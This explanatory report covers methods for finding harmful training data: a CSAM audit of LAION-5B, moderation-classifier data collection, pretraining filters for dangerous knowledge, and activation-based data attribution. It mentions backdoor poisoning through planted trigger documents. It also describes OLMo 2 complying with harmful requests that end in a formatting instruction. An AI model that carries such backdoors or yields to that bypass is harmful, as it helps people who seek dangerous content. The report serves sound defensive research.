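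The limit of 100 is uncertain because Souly and colleagues did not test any number of documents between 100 and 250, and other effects may take more or fewer. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar effect.

### The LAION-5B audit

Training data should contain no images of child sexual abuse, whatever their effect on the model. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links. LAION, the nonprofit that made the list, says it filtered the list for illegal content before releasing it.

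Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset, along with new ones that outside organizations then verified. The audit first compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, then looked for similar images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images.

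MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports 27 matches with known images in the first segment the researchers checked. Similarity queries seeded with those 27 returned 2,773 results. 404 Media reports that the whole audit found 3,226 suspected entries and that outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one confirmed image per 5.8 million entries, nearly 3,000 times rarer than the harmful transcripts in the company's pool.

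These counts are probably too low. Thiel concentrated on links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Thiel could find an abuse image that the classifier had missed only if it resembled one already found. About 30 percent of the links checked no longer worked, according to an interview with Thiel in Tech Policy Press, so Thiel could not examine those images. Anyone who had downloaded them earlier might still have them.

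LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Partner organizations supplied lists of known links and image fingerprints, and LAION removed the 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from the audit, as 404 Media reports. LAION (2024) claims only that the new version is clean of known links to suspected abuse images. Matching against a list can't find an image that nobody has reported. The release also doesn't affect older copies, and the Stanford Internet Observatory points out that no central authority hosts the data.

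### Collecting examples for content moderation

Developers train classifiers to recognize harmful text because people can word it in too many ways for matching to work. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected training examples for its moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats.

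In each round, the current classifier scored a large random sample of user traffic. The researchers then chose items for labeling in three ways:

- at random, to keep some of the labeled data representative
- at random from items that scored above a threshold, to find likely positives
- by uncertainty sampling, to improve the classifier

Each source of traffic was weighted in proportion to the square root of its number of items so that large sources would not dominate the selection. A source with 10,000 items therefore counted ten times as much as one with 100, instead of 100 times as much.

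Markov and colleagues tested the method starting with 6,000 labeled examples from public data. They ran three rounds, scoring 500,000 items and labeling about 2,000 in each. About 40 percent of the selected items were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4 percent of randomly chosen ones. Positives were 10 to 22 times as common among selected items, depending on the category. Hateful threats made up 0.67 percent of selected items and 0.03 percent of random ones, or about 13 positives per 2,000 labels instead of fewer than one.

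The comparison was only with random labeling, so it doesn't show whether the greedy policy would have found more. Some categories still had very few examples after several rounds, so the researchers added text from a language model.

Markov and colleagues expected such classifiers to help filter training data too. Several developers have since said they filter harmful text from pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly web text that a language model learns from first. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) note that none of these developers gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

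### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues built and published a filter of their own. They wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used a harmless stand-in for that knowledge. The main corpus had 410 million documents, and a smaller one for the final stage of training had 89 million. The filter has two stages:

1. A list of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target topics, flags any document that contains at least two of them. It flagged 8.42 percent of the main corpus and 9.36 percent of the smaller one.
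2. A classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The strong version of the filter skips the second stage and removes everything the list flags, about 35 million documents in the main corpus. Most of these were probably harmless. With its threshold at 0.5, the second-stage classifier would have removed only 0.94 percent of the main corpus, about a ninth of what the strong version removes. This many false alarms would be too expensive if experts were paid to read each flagged item, but here a false alarm only removes some harmless text from the training data.

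The strong filter worked well on the stand-in knowledge. Accuracy on questions that the model had to answer without seeing the options fell from 36.3 to 24.4 percent, about the level of guessing, while average accuracy on general tests fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 percent. The filtered models still lacked most of this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, but they could use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

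The term list missed about 194 of the 9,782 positives in a test set, for a recall of 98 percent. Those positives were scientific papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the same collection that had supplied the terms, so the list may miss a larger share of positives among ordinary web pages. A second test added 1,027 positives from the web, which raised recall to 98.2 percent. But the researchers had taken those pages from documents the list had already flagged, so it could not have missed any of them.

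The filter's recall on the corpus is unknown. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged documents would probably contain no harmful ones even if the filter had missed a few thousand among the 375 million. The filtered model's lack of knowledge about the harmful material is better evidence, because it suggests that the remaining harmful documents were too few to have much effect on the model.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate.

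### A single pass and an adaptive search

A filter, unlike an adaptive search, applies one fixed rule to every document. A developer can run it on many machines at once, but it will miss the same documents every time. The LAION-5B audit included one adaptive step, from known images to similar ones, and Markov and colleagues retrained their classifier after every round.

O'Brien and colleagues also improved their classifier using a language model's labels for about 75,000 web documents from the corpus. The term list had flagged all of these documents, so the labels could correct the list's false alarms but not its misses.

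The developer could run an active search on the unflagged documents to find harmful ones that the filter missed. Considering only the nearest neighbors of labeled documents would keep the computation manageable. Each miss that experts confirmed would provide new terms and a new training example for the filter. The developer would then rerun the improved filter on the whole corpus. Experts could not read all 35 million documents, but labeling a few thousand might reveal a kind of document that the filter overlooks.

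### Starting from a bad behavior

A developer who has seen a model misbehave can use *training data attribution* to look for the training examples that shaped the behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, distinguishes two main kinds. Verbatim attribution searches for training text that the output repeats. Gradient-based attribution estimates how much each example influenced the behavior, even if the output copies nothing from it.

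Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, search training data using a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data. In its last stage of training, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. Afterwards it sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused these requests before that stage, and it still refused them without the instruction.

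To find the pairs responsible, the researchers did the following:

1. They collected 150 prompts that triggered the behavior. For each, they ran a harmful response and a refusal through the earlier version of the model and subtracted the average activations of the refusal from those of the harmful response.
2. They averaged the 150 differences into a single direction, v.
3. For each training pair d, they subtracted the activations of the rejected response from those of the preferred one, which gave a direction v_d.
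4. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, (v · v_d) / (‖v‖ ‖v_d‖). This is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

Most of the top pairs were mislabeled. In these pairs, one response complied with a harmful request and the other refused, but an automatic grader had marked the harmful one as better.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped which response in each pair counted as better, and retrained the model. They compared their ranking with a gradient-based method and with a language model that rated how toxic each response was. The toxicity rating is a search by content because it uses only the text of the pair. The table shows the share of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, which was 7.6 percent without any change to the data.

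| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradient-based | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Toxicity rating | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

With 3,000 pairs removed, both other methods beat the activation method. The activation method did best when 30,000 pairs, or 8 percent of the data, were removed, but it beat the toxicity rating by only 0.7 percentage points. That lead could be chance, since results from removing random pairs varied by 1.5 points. The lead was larger when pairs were swapped instead of removed, but swapping 30,000 pairs also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5 to about 68 percent.

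Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the toxicity rating. The $30 excludes the work of finding the 150 prompts, which the toxicity rating doesn't need. To find them, the researchers generated about 3.2 million responses and had another model rate them.

Removing whole sources worked even better. Twenty language models had written the responses, and some appeared far more often than others among the top-ranked pairs. Xiao and Aranguri used a variant of their ranking to identify the four most overrepresented models, then removed every pair whose preferred response came from one of them. This reduced the harmful share to 1.2 percent.

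They first discovered the behavior by grouping prompts and training pairs with similar directions, then reading the groups. This method resembles rare category detection, but it would probably miss very rare items. Their example used a random sample of 350 pairs. If 250 of the 378,341 pairs were harmful in some new way, a sample of that size would have a 79 percent chance of containing none of them.

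All of these results concern one behavior in one family of models. Tracing is also harder without a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it generates during training, so earlier examples affect which ones it generates later. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines the limits of attribution in that setting.

### Choosing between content and behavior

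Search by content suits harms that someone can describe in advance, and it can work before any model has trained on the data. It is also the right method for illegal images, which must be removed whether or not they influence the model. But it can miss examples that look harmless and still cause bad behavior, and it may remove harmful-looking examples that had no bad effect.

Attribution can find examples that nobody would have thought to look for, but only after someone has seen the behavior. It would not help find the planted documents in the study by Souly and colleagues until a tester happened to use the trigger phrase. Once the phrase is known, an ordinary text search would find every document that contains it.

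A developer that has seen the behavior and can describe the harm can use both rankings. Experts could read the top few hundred examples from each, and the ones they confirm as harmful could seed an active search of the rest of the data. The developer should then retrain the model and test it again, because enough harmful examples may remain to matter even after many have been removed.
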